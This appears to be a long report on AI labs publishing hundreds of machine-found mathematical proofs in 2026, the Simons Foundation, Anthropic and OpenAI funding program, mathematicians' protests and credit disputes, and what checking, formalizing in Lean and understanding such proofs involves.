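This arrangement protects the work from the labs' interests. A company would be tempted to fund workshops on its most famous proofs, or to favor mathematicians who speak well of its models. Specialists might prefer to spend the money on an obscure result with a more useful method, or decide that some of the proofs are not worth studying. An existing funder can also start sooner than a new one, because it already has reviewers, rules on conflicts of interest and a way to pay universities. AGMAI excluded itself, which meant it would not distribute money it had asked the labs to provide.

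The recommendations end with comments on access to powerful models. Capucci (2026) summarized the document on the social network Mastodon the next morning. He reported AGMAI's view that labs would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equitable access to frontier models. He approved of this and of the opening request to stop.

Equal access would let specialists use the best models to make discoveries themselves. They could choose problems for what the solutions might teach, guide the search and understand each proof as it took shape. Many results would then follow the traditional route from the start, and fewer orphaned proofs would need funding. But readers would still be in short supply, because thousands of mathematicians with powerful models could produce more papers than a single lab. Access to a model is also of little use without enough computing time to run it.

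### How the program compares

The program matches AGMAI's requests about funding much better than its requests about how labs should behave.

| What AGMAI asked for | Reported terms of the program | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on internal models | None | Not addressed |
| Cite earlier work and write readable proofs | None for the labs' own manuscripts | Not addressed |
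| Use repositories that no lab controls | None | Not addressed |
| Disclose prompts, time and cost | None | Not addressed |
| Formalize proofs | Tools and computing that supported researchers could use for this | Met in part, with the work left to mathematicians |
| Report failed attempts | None | Not addressed |
| Pay for human understanding | $15 million in money and resources | Met, but the amount is hard to judge |
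| Let existing nonprofits choose what to fund | The Simons Foundation manages and awards the support | Met |
| Let the community lead | An open call for part of the support | Met in part |
| Fund summer schools and long-running groups | Workshops, conferences and other activities | Too little detail |
| Give all mathematicians equitable access to frontier models | Models and computing for supported researchers | Met in part |

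The closest match is the choice of the Simons Foundation, the kind of established nonprofit AGMAI had in mind. The open call lets mathematicians propose their own projects, and AGMAI wanted the community to lead. The extent of that leadership depends on who selects the proposals and how much of the support goes through the call, neither of which the foundation has disclosed. If outside mathematicians make most of the decisions, the program will fully meet this request.

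It is harder to say whether the labs are paying enough. AGMAI wanted support to grow with the importance and complexity of the results, but the partners announced a fixed total. EconoTimes counted 372 families of results in OpenAI's October release. Divided equally, OpenAI's $5 million would come to about $13,400 per family, enough to bring six specialists together for a week if travel and lodging cost $2,000 per person. In practice the shares would be unequal, since some of the results deserve months of study and others very little. Judging by Woit's figure, the pledge is only about half of what OpenAI spent on solving Navier–Stokes alone.

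Most of the unmet requests concern things that only a lab can do, such as publishing its prompts and counting its failed attempts. OpenAI and Anthropic could have promised to do these things when they announced the money, but the reported terms contain no such promise. OpenAI had separately promised better citations and exposition with its October 6 release.

This gap could affect how mathematicians use the grants. AGMAI wanted labs to clean up their manuscripts first and to fund human help with whatever the models could not do. If labs keep releasing rough manuscripts, the program may end up paying researchers to spend much of their time finding missing citations and translating odd terminology, which AGMAI wanted the labs to do.

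OpenAI also kept announcing results. On October 26, 11 days after the partners announced the program, it presented three more discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and said OpenAI had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who organize groups to understand the results. The experts also advised on how to release the results.

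This is closer to what AGMAI wanted than publishing hundreds of papers at once, because OpenAI arranged for people to study the results as part of the release. But OpenAI chose the experts, while AGMAI had wanted the community to lead. Mathematicians in a field might have picked other people or decided to work on a different problem first.

The program also only partly meets the request for model access. AGMAI was concerned with all mathematicians, but a professor at a small university who does not win a grant gains nothing from this part of the program. Grant winners will be able to work with the systems that are solving the open problems if they can use the labs' internal models. If they get only models that are already on sale, the labs will keep the advantage that AGMAI objected to in its opening paragraph.

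AGMAI addressed its advice to every lab with a significant influence on mathematics, but only Anthropic and OpenAI joined the program. Google, for example, is not a partner. If Google's models produce proofs that nobody understands, mathematicians may have to use its competitors' money to study them.

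## Was the money a response to protests by mathematicians?

The money was probably in part a response to the protests, at least for OpenAI. On October 6 the company promised to pay for workshops on AI-generated mathematics, after four weeks of public protest and one week after AGMAI had asked AI labs for such funding. The best-known protest against the October 6 release came a day after that promise, so it cannot have prompted it.

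The idea that protests led to the money comes mainly from Euronews. On October 16, the day after the partners announced the program, Euronews ran a headline presenting OpenAI's $5 million as an attempt to solve a backlash problem. Just below the headline, it quoted the complaint by the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) that nobody had asked for "this work". AHM had written that sentence nine days earlier, about the 722 manuscripts, but a reader could easily take it as a reaction to the money.

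Stenlund, whose Swedish report cites Euronews, wrote that the criticism "is seen as" a reason for the donation, but did not say who sees it that way. EconoTimes covered the same announcements without mentioning any protest. The claim that criticism prompted the donation is therefore one news organization's interpretation, which a second repeated. Judging it requires knowing what mathematicians were objecting to, and when.

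### The Fields medalists' declaration

Twenty-five holders of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) on September 11, after about a week of discussion. Terence Tao, one of the 25, regretted that they had not consulted more widely, but they thought the matter too urgent to wait. A week later the declaration had more than 7,000 signatures, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), a post on a group blog for mathematicians.

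The medalists began by conceding that language models had improved enough in a few months to solve major open problems in many fields. They objected to companies treating solved problems as the goal, and were not arguing that the proofs were wrong or the problems easy.

Mathematicians value famous problems largely because solving them takes new ideas. Anyone who solved one had almost certainly found a new method, which others could then study, simplify and teach. The medalists called these problems "landmarks and lighthouses" that show how well mathematicians understand the mathematics around them. But they described solving the problems as "only a tool and proxy" for the real aim, conceptual understanding. An AI solution that nobody has studied does not show that mathematicians have gained that understanding.

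They also said that advisers often suggest a problem because working on it will develop a student's skills, and that if a model solves it first, the student gets the answer without the training.

The medalists also complained that companies rushed to announce solutions, leaving no time for a proper write-up or for citing earlier work, which raised "severe attribution and plagiarism questions". They warned that producing true-or-false statements ever faster could "destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas", a prediction that a summer of AI proofs was too short to test.

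The mathematicians who protested did not reject AI, which they thought could speed up genuine study. They also did not ask for money. The closest they came was writing that ideas conceived by AI would never be "fully alive" unless willing mathematicians developed them. Paying those mathematicians helps with this part of the complaint, but it does not slow the announcements or stop companies from using famous problems as benchmarks.

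Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that the medalists' objections "will not age well". He agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argued that mathematicians have repeatedly changed their minds about what counts as understanding, and even as a proof. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. He wrote that it might take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret an AI proof, and that this is not necessarily a flaw. Nguyen's employer competes in this field, but his example is fair, though it leaves open who would pay mathematicians to interpret the proofs.

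On September 17, Timothy Gowers, another Fields medalist, published his reasons for not signing the declaration. Four days later AGMAI introduced its members, who included Gowers and Martin Hairer, one of the 25. So the group that asked the labs for funding included people who had disagreed about whether to sign it.

### The dispute over credit for Navier–Stokes

The declaration came three days after a bitter argument over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on closely related problems and had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that OpenAI started its own effort on September 1, after its researchers heard rumors that someone had solved two Millennium Prize Problems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed that rumors about Anthropic's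 models had prompted the effort: "We were curious if ours could do it too."

Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had rushed to pursue an approach it learned about from the pair's work, and whether their Codex material had helped its model. He also objected to how OpenAI had negotiated with him over authorship. He alleged that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, wanted Alpöge removed as an author because Alpöge works at Anthropic. Buckmaster wrote that when he said he would go public, Bubeck asked, "Why would you ruin your career?"

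Bubeck gave his own account the same day, summarized in TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, and Altman backed him. Bubeck said he "never ever" asked to remove Alpöge as an author of Alpöge's own work. According to Bubeck, the two sides were discussing whether Buckmaster might be lead author on a rewrite of OpenAI's proof, and he remarked that this would be simpler if Alpöge did not work for Anthropic. He thought it inappropriate for a competitor's employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. He apologized for his remark about Buckmaster's career, calling it an "extremely poor choice of words", and said he had retracted it immediately.

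The two accounts are closer than the headlines suggested. In *No. 025* of the newsletter on AI in science, Torres (2026) also said Buckmaster's complaint concerned a write-up of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, not the pair's own papers. The men disagree about whether Bubeck demanded Alpöge's exclusion or only said it would make things easier, and about whether the career remark was a threat. TNW pointed out that no independent process has tested either version.

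OpenAI denied using the pair's work and said it had not accessed their specific user data. Bubeck added that his team saw none of the pair's results before the pair released them, and that the two proofs differ significantly. But the company wrote that, "while unlikely", it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. TNW said it would help settle the matter to know which products and plans the pair used and whether OpenAI could train on that data, and to see the logs of OpenAI's agents.

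Quanta Magazine reported that OpenAI acknowledged Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to the result on the Euler equations and claimed only Navier–Stokes for itself. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, said the heroes of the story were Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whose strategy both teams had used. Martínez-Zoroa said he would have liked to finish the work with Córdoba but was "very happy" for Buckmaster.

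A second complaint soon followed. Torres' newsletter passed on a report, from another researcher's post, that Andreas Thom and Gabor Kun believed OpenAI's model had absorbed their ChatGPT conversations about infinite groups. One of the ten results OpenAI published in August had settled the question they were discussing. The report describes a suspicion, not evidence of copying. Torres thought it suggested a pattern, but two untested allegations are weak support for one. They do show why mathematicians were worried about putting unpublished ideas into a company's tools.

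The program would not settle either dispute. Workshops might produce better rules on credit, but they cannot establish what a model learned from whom.

### The Association for Human Mathematics

AHM introduced itself on September 12, the day after the medalists' declaration. In its announcement on Proofs and Prompts, the Association for Human Mathematics (2026) described itself as a collective of mathematicians at all career stages who wanted to protect their subject "from the jaws of AI companies". AHM was setting up working groups focused on teaching, hiring and journal policies.

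Anyone in mathematical research, from graduate students upward, can join the Association for Human Mathematics free of charge. Members publicly promise not to give commercial AI companies their labor, knowledge, advice or publicity, and not to publish AI-generated mathematical texts. In early October, the association's *Members* page listed 808 people, 532 of whom had also promised not to use AI in their research at all.

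The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) had hundreds of named members, but they were a small part of the profession. The medalists' declaration had about nine times as many signatures. On its home page, AHM claims to represent only mathematicians who share its values.

On October 7, AHM's communications group responded in *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026). The statement called the publication of more than 700 files at once "a demonstration of power" and rejected OpenAI's view that the release advanced mathematics. It accused the company of ignoring AGMAI's request not to test advanced problems on internal models, and of "total disregard for the norms of scientific research". It urged mathematicians "to discontinue their work with OpenAI".

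Stenlund reported that AHM had accused OpenAI of plagiarism, but AHM's wording on October 7 was narrower. AHM mentioned that OpenAI was defending lawsuits over alleged plagiarism but did not say that the company had plagiarized the manuscripts.

OpenAI had kept using an internal model on open problems, but it had followed some of AGMAI's other advice, so the charge of total disregard goes too far. Along with the manuscripts, it published ten summaries of the model's reasoning, figures on how many problems the model had attempted and estimates of the computing used. An average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a commercial product.

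Tao republished the Association for Human Mathematics statement on his blog as a guest post, which brought it to many more readers but did not make him a co-author of the statement or a supporter of the boycott.

Money was also unlikely to meet AHM's demands. AHM wants mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, so workshops that OpenAI funds on its own results are unlikely to placate it.

### Milder critics and admirers

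Other critics wanted OpenAI to publish differently. Alex Townsend of Cornell suggested that it first release the manuscripts with Lean-verified proofs, then post the rest separately with a request for help checking them, 凤凰网 reported. Andrew Sutherland of MIT approved of how quickly OpenAI corrected its errors, but said it had more to do to regain trust. Funding for evaluation is closer to what these two wanted than to anything AHM had asked for, although OpenAI could have followed Townsend's advice without funding any grants.

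Many mathematicians were impressed, and some were delighted. Fefferman said he was "thrilled" that somebody had solved Navier–Stokes. Two days after the announcement, the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the solution "a milestone in the history of mathematics", but also raised questions about authorship, credit and access to research tools.

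The October release drew similar praise. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, quotes Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers, as saying of one proof, "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal". Roman Sauer told Proofs and Prompts for *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he was "stunned". OpenAI's model had used his favorite trick, which replaces a geometric space with a different kind of object from another branch of mathematics, and two papers based on it to solve two problems that seemed unrelated.

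Tim Santens wrote in the same collection that one of the results, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers, was something he had considered "complete science fiction". He added that much could be said about the behavior of AI labs. Many mathematicians were probably both impressed by the results and critical of the labs, so it is misleading to divide them into protesters and supporters.

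In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), published nine days after the partners announced the program, András Juhász of Oxford argued more generally against some of the protests. He wrote that mathematicians, himself included, fear for their jobs, and that this fear is confused with the purpose of research in many recent statements. He wanted to preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but not to keep problems unsolved merely to protect a familiar way of working.

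Juhász and the 25 medalists both treat human understanding as central, and the medalists did not ask anyone to keep problems unsolved forever. They disagree about whether getting a large number of solutions quickly helps people understand. Paying mathematicians to study the proofs makes sense on either view, which may be why the companies could offer it more easily than a pause.

Nobody has measured how common each opinion is. The declaration's signatures, AHM's membership list and the reactions on Proofs and Prompts all come from people who chose to speak up.

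### What the dates show

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| September 8 | OpenAI announces its Navier–Stokes proof and the credit dispute becomes public |
| September 11 | Twenty-five Fields medalists publish their declaration |
| September 12 | AHM announces its founding |
| September 21 | AGMAI introduces itself |
| September 29 | AGMAI asks labs to help fund human understanding of their results |
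| October 6 | OpenAI releases 722 manuscripts and promises to fund workshops |
| October 7 | OpenAI withdraws three manuscripts; AHM calls on mathematicians to stop working with the company |
| October 15 | The Simons Foundation, Anthropic and OpenAI announce the $15 million program |
| October 16 | Euronews connects OpenAI's $5 million with a backlash |

In the post that introduced the manuscripts, OpenAI promised to fund "a series of workshops, conferences, and special programs" to help people understand major results produced by AI. It said it would share more soon, but didn't name an amount, partner or date. The program announced nine days later funds much the same activities, so it is almost certainly how OpenAI chose to keep that promise.

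This rules out both AHM's October 7 statement and the embarrassment over the withdrawn manuscripts as the origin of the money. Either could still have influenced what happened next, for example by making OpenAI hurry or offer a larger sum, but there was not much time for that. The Simons Foundation last edited its announcement on the afternoon of October 14, one week after AHM's statement. Three organizations can agree on $15 million in a week, but it would be unusually fast, and they had probably started talking earlier.

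Both the September protests and AGMAI's request came before the promise, but the request is the better explanation because it was so specific. AGMAI asked labs to pay for human understanding, and a week later OpenAI offered to do so. In the same post, OpenAI said it had consulted AGMAI and had drawn on its public recommendations in deciding how to release the results. It did not say that the funding was also AGMAI's idea, but the resemblance is unlikely to be a coincidence.

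The protest and the request are also hard to separate. OpenAI approached mathematicians about an advisory board in the same weeks that thousands of their colleagues were signing the medalists' declaration. Hairer cited the declaration as one of his reasons for joining AGMAI. Without the anger in September, AGMAI might not have formed so quickly, and OpenAI would have had less reason to follow its advice.

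But OpenAI was trying to win mathematicians over before the protests grew. In August it acknowledged the concerns behind the Leiden Declaration, invited leading mathematicians to its offices and offered free access to its models. It also had a practical reason to pay for workshops, since its staff could not digest hundreds of proofs across most areas of mathematics. Mathematicians might well have received some support without any protest, though perhaps later, or as ChatGPT accounts instead of cash.

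### Why Anthropic took part

AHM's statement does not mention Anthropic. In the Navier–Stokes dispute, the Anthropic employee was among those complaining about OpenAI. If the program were only meant to calm anger at OpenAI, Anthropic would have had little reason to contribute $5 million to help a competitor.

But Anthropic also faced criticism. The medalists wrote about AI companies in general, and AHM's members promise not to work with any of them. In September, Anthropic was one of two companies named in *Open Letter about the Mathathon*. Caltech had scheduled the Mathathon to begin on October 30. Participants would try to solve open research problems by prompting language models, and Anthropic and OpenAI were to supply $2 million in AI credits.

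The letter's signers expected the event to leave other people with proofs to check. They complained that mathematicians had to verify, explain and sometimes discredit each new AI result, and that this labor "goes uncompensated, uncredited, and unacknowledged". Of the September protests, this one comes closest to a demand for payment, and the complaint applied equally to Anthropic and OpenAI.

AGMAI's request also went to every major lab, so Anthropic may have just agreed to it. Or it may not have wanted OpenAI to be the only company supporting mathematicians. Anthropic had been giving researchers free credits since 2025, well before these events, and may have seen the program as a natural extension of that. The equal sums of $5 million suggest that someone, possibly the foundation, coordinated the two offers.

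Google did not join, although its models also do research mathematics and both the general criticism and AGMAI's request applied to it. So neither the criticism nor the request was enough by itself to make a lab pay. OpenAI had the most damage to repair, which may explain why it made the first promise, but not why Anthropic joined and Google did not.

### The companies' stated reasons

Neither company said it was responding to protests. OpenAI cited human understanding and new discoveries. Anthropic acknowledged that using AI well in mathematics and other sciences takes time, effort and resources, according to 凤凰网. The foundation said it wanted to help mathematicians navigate the rapid rise of AI in their field.

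These statements are weak evidence either way, because a company would probably say much the same thing whether it gave the money to quiet its critics or because it sincerely wanted to help. OpenAI did say on October 6 that it would "continue to act on feedback from the community", which at least shows that it wanted to appear responsive to mathematicians.

Better evidence would have to come from inside the organizations. Nobody has published when the three partners began talking, who approached whom, or whether OpenAI and AGMAI had privately discussed funding before September 29. If the talks began in August, the September protests could have affected only the program's size or timing. A late September start would greatly strengthen the case that the protests mattered.

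### Protest after the pledge

Criticism of OpenAI continued after the commitment. On October 27, theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, quoted a new AGMAI statement asking OpenAI to release work it was holding back. The day before, OpenAI had said it was asking outside experts to organize the study of new results. AGMAI expressed "great respect" for the scientists involved, but wanted understanding to develop in the open, with the same access for everyone. OpenAI had said it was waiting for a Lean formalization. Since that was now finished, AGMAI saw "no scientific reason" for further delay.

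Three weeks later, *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) made a harsher attack, calling the October 6 release "industrial pollution" of mathematics. The two computer scientists had argued in 1979, with Alan Perlis, that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticizing and reusing it. They now wrote that 722 unexamined manuscripts would use up the limited attention this process depends on.

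Both complaints concern how OpenAI releases its results, which the program leaves to the company.

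## What does it take to check and understand a proof written by AI?

A computer can now check nearly every line of an AI proof. People still have to confirm that the proof establishes the right theorem, find its key idea, trace where that idea came from, simplify the argument and teach it. The Simons Foundation and its partners want the program to support this work. The October 6 release is the best guide to how much of it there is.

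### What OpenAI released on October 6

OpenAI tried an internal model on about 4,000 open problems and published 722 manuscripts, which it grouped into 372 families of related results. EconoTimes explained that a family can include related proofs or consequences, so the number of manuscripts overstates the number of problems solved.

Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) broke the total down further. By OpenAI's count, the model had fully solved 63 percent of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27 percent. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6 percent of the problems it tried. Specialists had failed to solve any of these problems, and 90 of them appear on an AI-ranked list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics.

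Most of the results were cheap to find. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reported that most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimated that OpenAI's average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking cost $100 to $1,000 per result. On that estimate, the computing for all 372 results cost between $37,000 and $372,000, excluding failed attempts. OpenAI said that its standard procedure had not produced the most striking result, on the Riemann zeta function, so that one probably took far more computing.

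Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, which disprove a general claim by giving a case where it fails. These are often easier to check, because the reader can concentrate on one object. Most of the others are general proofs, which a reader has to follow through every case.

Reports differ on what share of the results came with Lean proofs. Leech and colleagues gave 42 percent on October 10, and 凤凰网 still gave about 42 percent of the main results on November 10. The next day, *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on AI and mathematics, put the share at about a third. In November, the Xena Project, a blog about Lean, reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45 percent of the papers came with Lean code. The figures may differ partly because some reports counted results and others counted papers. OpenAI had also promised to keep adding formalizations.

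Based on the 42 percent figure, about 156 of the main results had a Lean proof and 216 did not. Anyone reading one of those 216 first has to ask whether it is correct.

### How one wrong sign undid three manuscripts

On October 7, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 others. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that a single sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. One of those two was about the Hodge conjecture, which is also a Millennium Prize Problem. The conjecture predicts which features of a shape defined by polynomial equations come from smaller shapes of the same kind.

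凤凰网 described what went wrong:

1. Under the manuscript's own conventions, a certain value should have been −1.
2. In the proof, the model used +1 instead.
3. With +1, a count that the argument depended on came out as zero.
4. The model then applied a theorem that requires this count to be zero.
5. With the correct sign, the count is not zero, so the theorem does not apply and the argument fails.

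A made-up formula shows how a wrong sign can undermine a proof. If the count were 3 − 3s, where s is the sign, then s = +1 would give 0 and s = −1 would give 6. With the wrong sign, the conclusion would have no support even if every later step were correct. The theorem may still be true, but the manuscript does not prove it.

Human mathematicians make such mistakes too, and Leech and colleagues called repairs normal in frontier mathematics. The count of 17 faulty manuscripts out of 722 is low, but it includes only those in which somebody found an error within a day, when few specialists could have read more than a handful.

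A mathematician who cites an older theorem can usually rely on years of other people's reading, but a new proof in the October 6 release may depend on another new proof from the same model. The manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem, for example, depends on two other results in the release that nobody had confirmed by October 10. Four manuscripts cite the one on the zeta function. Readers therefore have to work out which results support the others and check those first.

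A complete Lean proof could not have contained this sign error, because Lean would have worked out the value from the definition and rejected any step that used a different one.

### Does the formal statement match the theorem?

Once a proof is in Lean, somebody has to compare the formal statement with the theorem in the paper. The noze article *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, about OpenAI's August release, points out that a mismatch causes no error message.

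Suppose a paper makes a claim about all shapes that are both smooth and small, but the formal version defines "small" so strictly that no smooth shape qualifies. Any claim about such shapes is then true, because there are none. Lean will accept a proof of a line or two, but we learn nothing from it about the shapes in the paper.

As of October 10, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in the release matched the original problems, according to Leech and colleagues. How long this check takes depends more on the definitions than on the length of the proof. The paper on the zeta function is 199 pages long, but its formal statement is only nine lines and uses the definition of the function in Lean's main library. A number theorist who knows a little Lean can read it in a few minutes. In a field whose basic objects nobody has yet defined in Lean, the statement may need hundreds of lines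 of new definitions, and a mistake in any of them can change the meaning of the theorem.

This stage requires knowing both the mathematics and how to write it in Lean, and few people know both. *The NSF Mathematics Institutes* (Roberts, 2026) describes a week-long workshop in October 2025 where specialists in partial differential equations, the kind that describe heat and the flow of fluids, worked with people who knew how to write mathematics in Lean. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a number theorist who joined by video, would not normally work with such specialists. He said that he and one of them could write code together that neither could have written alone.

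### Running the checker

Running the checker is the most mechanical part of the work. Anyone with a large enough computer can download the files and see whether Lean accepts them. They should also look for ways the code might avoid the check. In the ten main files of the August release, noze found no added axioms (assumptions without proof) and no command that makes Lean trust the output of a compiled program.

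Until this summer, writing the Lean proof was the slow part. In May, Meta published a paper on AI formalizations of 26 mathematics textbooks, but the formalizations were full of errors, Quanta Magazine reported. In September, Anthropic's agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days and about 13 million lines of code, and experts were satisfied with the result. By November 9, Anthropic could do the same job in 30 hours, about nine times as fast.

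AI also began to check older proofs written by humans. In 2013, Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. He had to fix problems in the first version, and the argument grew to more than 500 pages. A formal check confirmed it in November 2026. Nobody knows the proof of the classification of finite simple groups from beginning to end, but according to Quanta Magazine, the company Axiom Math formalized it and found 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers.

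On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. He had found the proof with Claude, and it is 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A human referee reading one line per second for eight hours a day would have needed 590 days to read it.

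At this speed, the results without a Lean proof may soon have one. Some probably contain errors, and the model may be able to repair many of them. It would therefore be a mistake to spend much of the program's money on paying people to search 216 manuscripts for sign errors. Formalizing the manuscripts first would mostly take computing time, which the two companies are offering anyway.

### Finding the key idea

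A correct proof may run to hundreds of pages, most of them routine. To learn from it, a specialist has to find the few new steps and work out why they succeed where earlier attempts failed.

The manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem is a good example. It concerns equations made from whole numbers, unknowns, addition and multiplication, such as y² = x³ − 2. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can tell, for every such equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The question remained open for solutions in fractions. The obvious plan was to use equations to pick out the whole numbers among the fractions, which would reduce the new question to the old one, but nobody could find a way to do this. The model's 62-page proof never picks out the whole numbers. Readers who know this can look for the new idea in whatever replaces that step.

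For the result on the zeta function, specialists also had to judge how new the ideas were. The points where this function equals zero determine how regularly the primes are spaced. The relevant zeros lie in a vertical strip of width 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on its center line. Before October, mathematicians could exclude them only from a narrowing sliver at the edge. The model proved that none have a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none have a real part below 1/8 either, so a quarter of the strip is empty. The number of primes below x therefore differs from the predicted number by at most roughly x^(7/8).

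The number theorist Frank Calegari called this "a very strong intermediate result" and said nobody had imagined a proof of it that did not also prove the Riemann hypothesis. But another early reader, whom Leech and colleagues quote with a question mark, thought "nothing much" in it was original. The proof uses a new sieve, a method for filtering numbers by their divisors. According to the manuscript, its contribution was to make two existing methods of comparison compatible.

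Both judgments could be right, because a surprising theorem can come from a modest new idea. The idea matters more to anyone planning a workshop. Six weeks later, the proof of the full Riemann hypothesis superseded the 7/8 theorem and strengthened most of its consequences, but people who had studied the sieve still had a new tool.

Specialists got furthest with the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis formulated in 2009. In early November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof found by an internal Anthropic model. The conjecture concerns programs that answer a yes-or-no question by reading parts of a long string of bits. A quantum computer can sometimes answer with far fewer reads than an ordinary computer, and the conjecture limits how often that can happen.

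The conjecture implies this limit by a short argument. If a quantum program reads the input T times, its chance of answering yes is a polynomial in the input bits, of degree at most 2T. Under the conjecture, at least one bit has a substantial influence on the polynomial's value unless the polynomial is nearly constant. An ordinary computer can read that bit, put its value into the polynomial, find the most influential remaining bit and repeat. After a moderate number of reads, the polynomial is nearly constant for most inputs, and the computer can give the answer. So on most inputs, the quantum computer cannot use exponentially fewer reads than the ordinary one.

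Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that experts have also worked through and understood the proof of the conjecture itself. The proof has a Lean certificate, so they could concentrate on how it works.

Justin Solomon, an associate dean of engineering at MIT, said on the podcast *Odd Lots* that he had given up on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof within the opening pages, according to 凤凰网. He doesn't specialize in fluid equations, but much of the audience for a famous theorem is like him. They know a lot of mathematics and need someone to explain this part of it.

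People could also leave the explaining to AI, a possibility Aaronson (2026) raised in *The Mathocalypse* while arguing for keeping humans at the center. He knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. One speeds up the Fourier transform, a calculation used throughout signal processing, by so little that he did not expect anybody to deploy it soon. But he had no doubt that if mathematicians understood the ideas in all 372 results, they would do new things with them, some of them practical. Human understanding would be less necessary for anyone content to have AI models understand and apply the ideas. Models can certainly help people learn, for instance by answering a reader's questions at any time, but the reader still has to spend hours learning.

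### Citing, simplifying and teaching

Citing earlier work properly also takes specialists, because they recognize where a method comes from. Roman Sauer, for instance, found his own favorite trick in two of the October manuscripts. After OpenAI's August results, Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* described the company's model as far behind humans in academic rigor. OpenAI promised better citations for future releases, but readers still have to do much of the work of tracing methods to their sources in the October manuscripts.

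OpenAI published the prompts and a summary of what the model tried for only ten of the results. For the rest, a reader who suspects that a key step comes from a particular paper can compare the proof with that paper but cannot see whether anyone pointed the model to it. Without a record of what the model tried, it is also harder to learn from its failures. Human authors can tell a seminar audience which approaches they abandoned and why, and students learn a good deal from that.

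AI can now shorten a proof before many people have read it, whereas mathematicians usually simplify a proof after understanding it. On November 25, five days after Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 76,000-line version appeared. At 50 lines per page, it would fill about 1,500 pages, compared with 340,000 for the original. Michael Rubinstein (2026) reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that his computer checks had confirmed the shorter version as well.

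A determined group of mathematicians could study 1,500 pages. But the length of the code also depends on how much it reuses from existing libraries and how wordily the model writes, so it is a poor measure of how difficult the ideas are. A good lecture on the proof would leave out nearly all of those lines and explain why the rest had to work.

Outside researchers went further and re-proved an OpenAI result on multiplying square matrices, which are grids of numbers, as Andreas Maier (2026) reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The schoolbook method takes about n³ operations to multiply two n-by-n matrices. Decades of work had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and in October OpenAI published a method that brought it down to 2.25. In November OpenAI added a proof that no method can achieve a lower exponent.

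People who re-prove a theorem have to decide what each step is for, and they are likely to notice a gap when they try to fill it themselves. They may also find a shorter route, as Will Sawin did with the unit-distance proof in May. Re-proving a theorem is stronger evidence of understanding than a shorter file, because a model can compress its own code without anyone learning why the theorem is true.

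Teaching spreads an idea beyond the few people who first understood it. Institutes have long run courses for this purpose, some with large effects. In 2012, an institute at UCLA held a summer school on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, told Roberts that it had "jump-started a community" and drawn in many young mathematicians. Months before there were hundreds of AI proofs to discuss, the American Institute of Mathematics planned a series of weeklong workshops on AI in number theory, algebra and analysis for the year after April 2026.

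Organizers should choose carefully which skills to teach. In the October 2025 workshop on differential equations, experts spent a week formalizing the basics of the subject in Lean. Eleven months later, an AI model formalized and verified the entire Navier–Stokes proof in 17 hours. A course on writing Lean code by hand may be out of date by the time it starts. Learning to read a formal statement, or to recognize the main idea of a proof, should be useful for longer.

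### OpenAI's trial of outside "shepherds"

OpenAI asked outside "shepherds" to organize groups of readers for the three results it announced on October 26, and they recommended three different release strategies.

The mathematical result concerns the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how small a set can be if it contains a needle pointing in every direction, and a related question about how waves spread. In computer science, the model disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that the worst-case time a computer needs to decide whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true grows exponentially with the number of variables. The physics result is about whether quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds quarks together, exists as a precise mathematical object.

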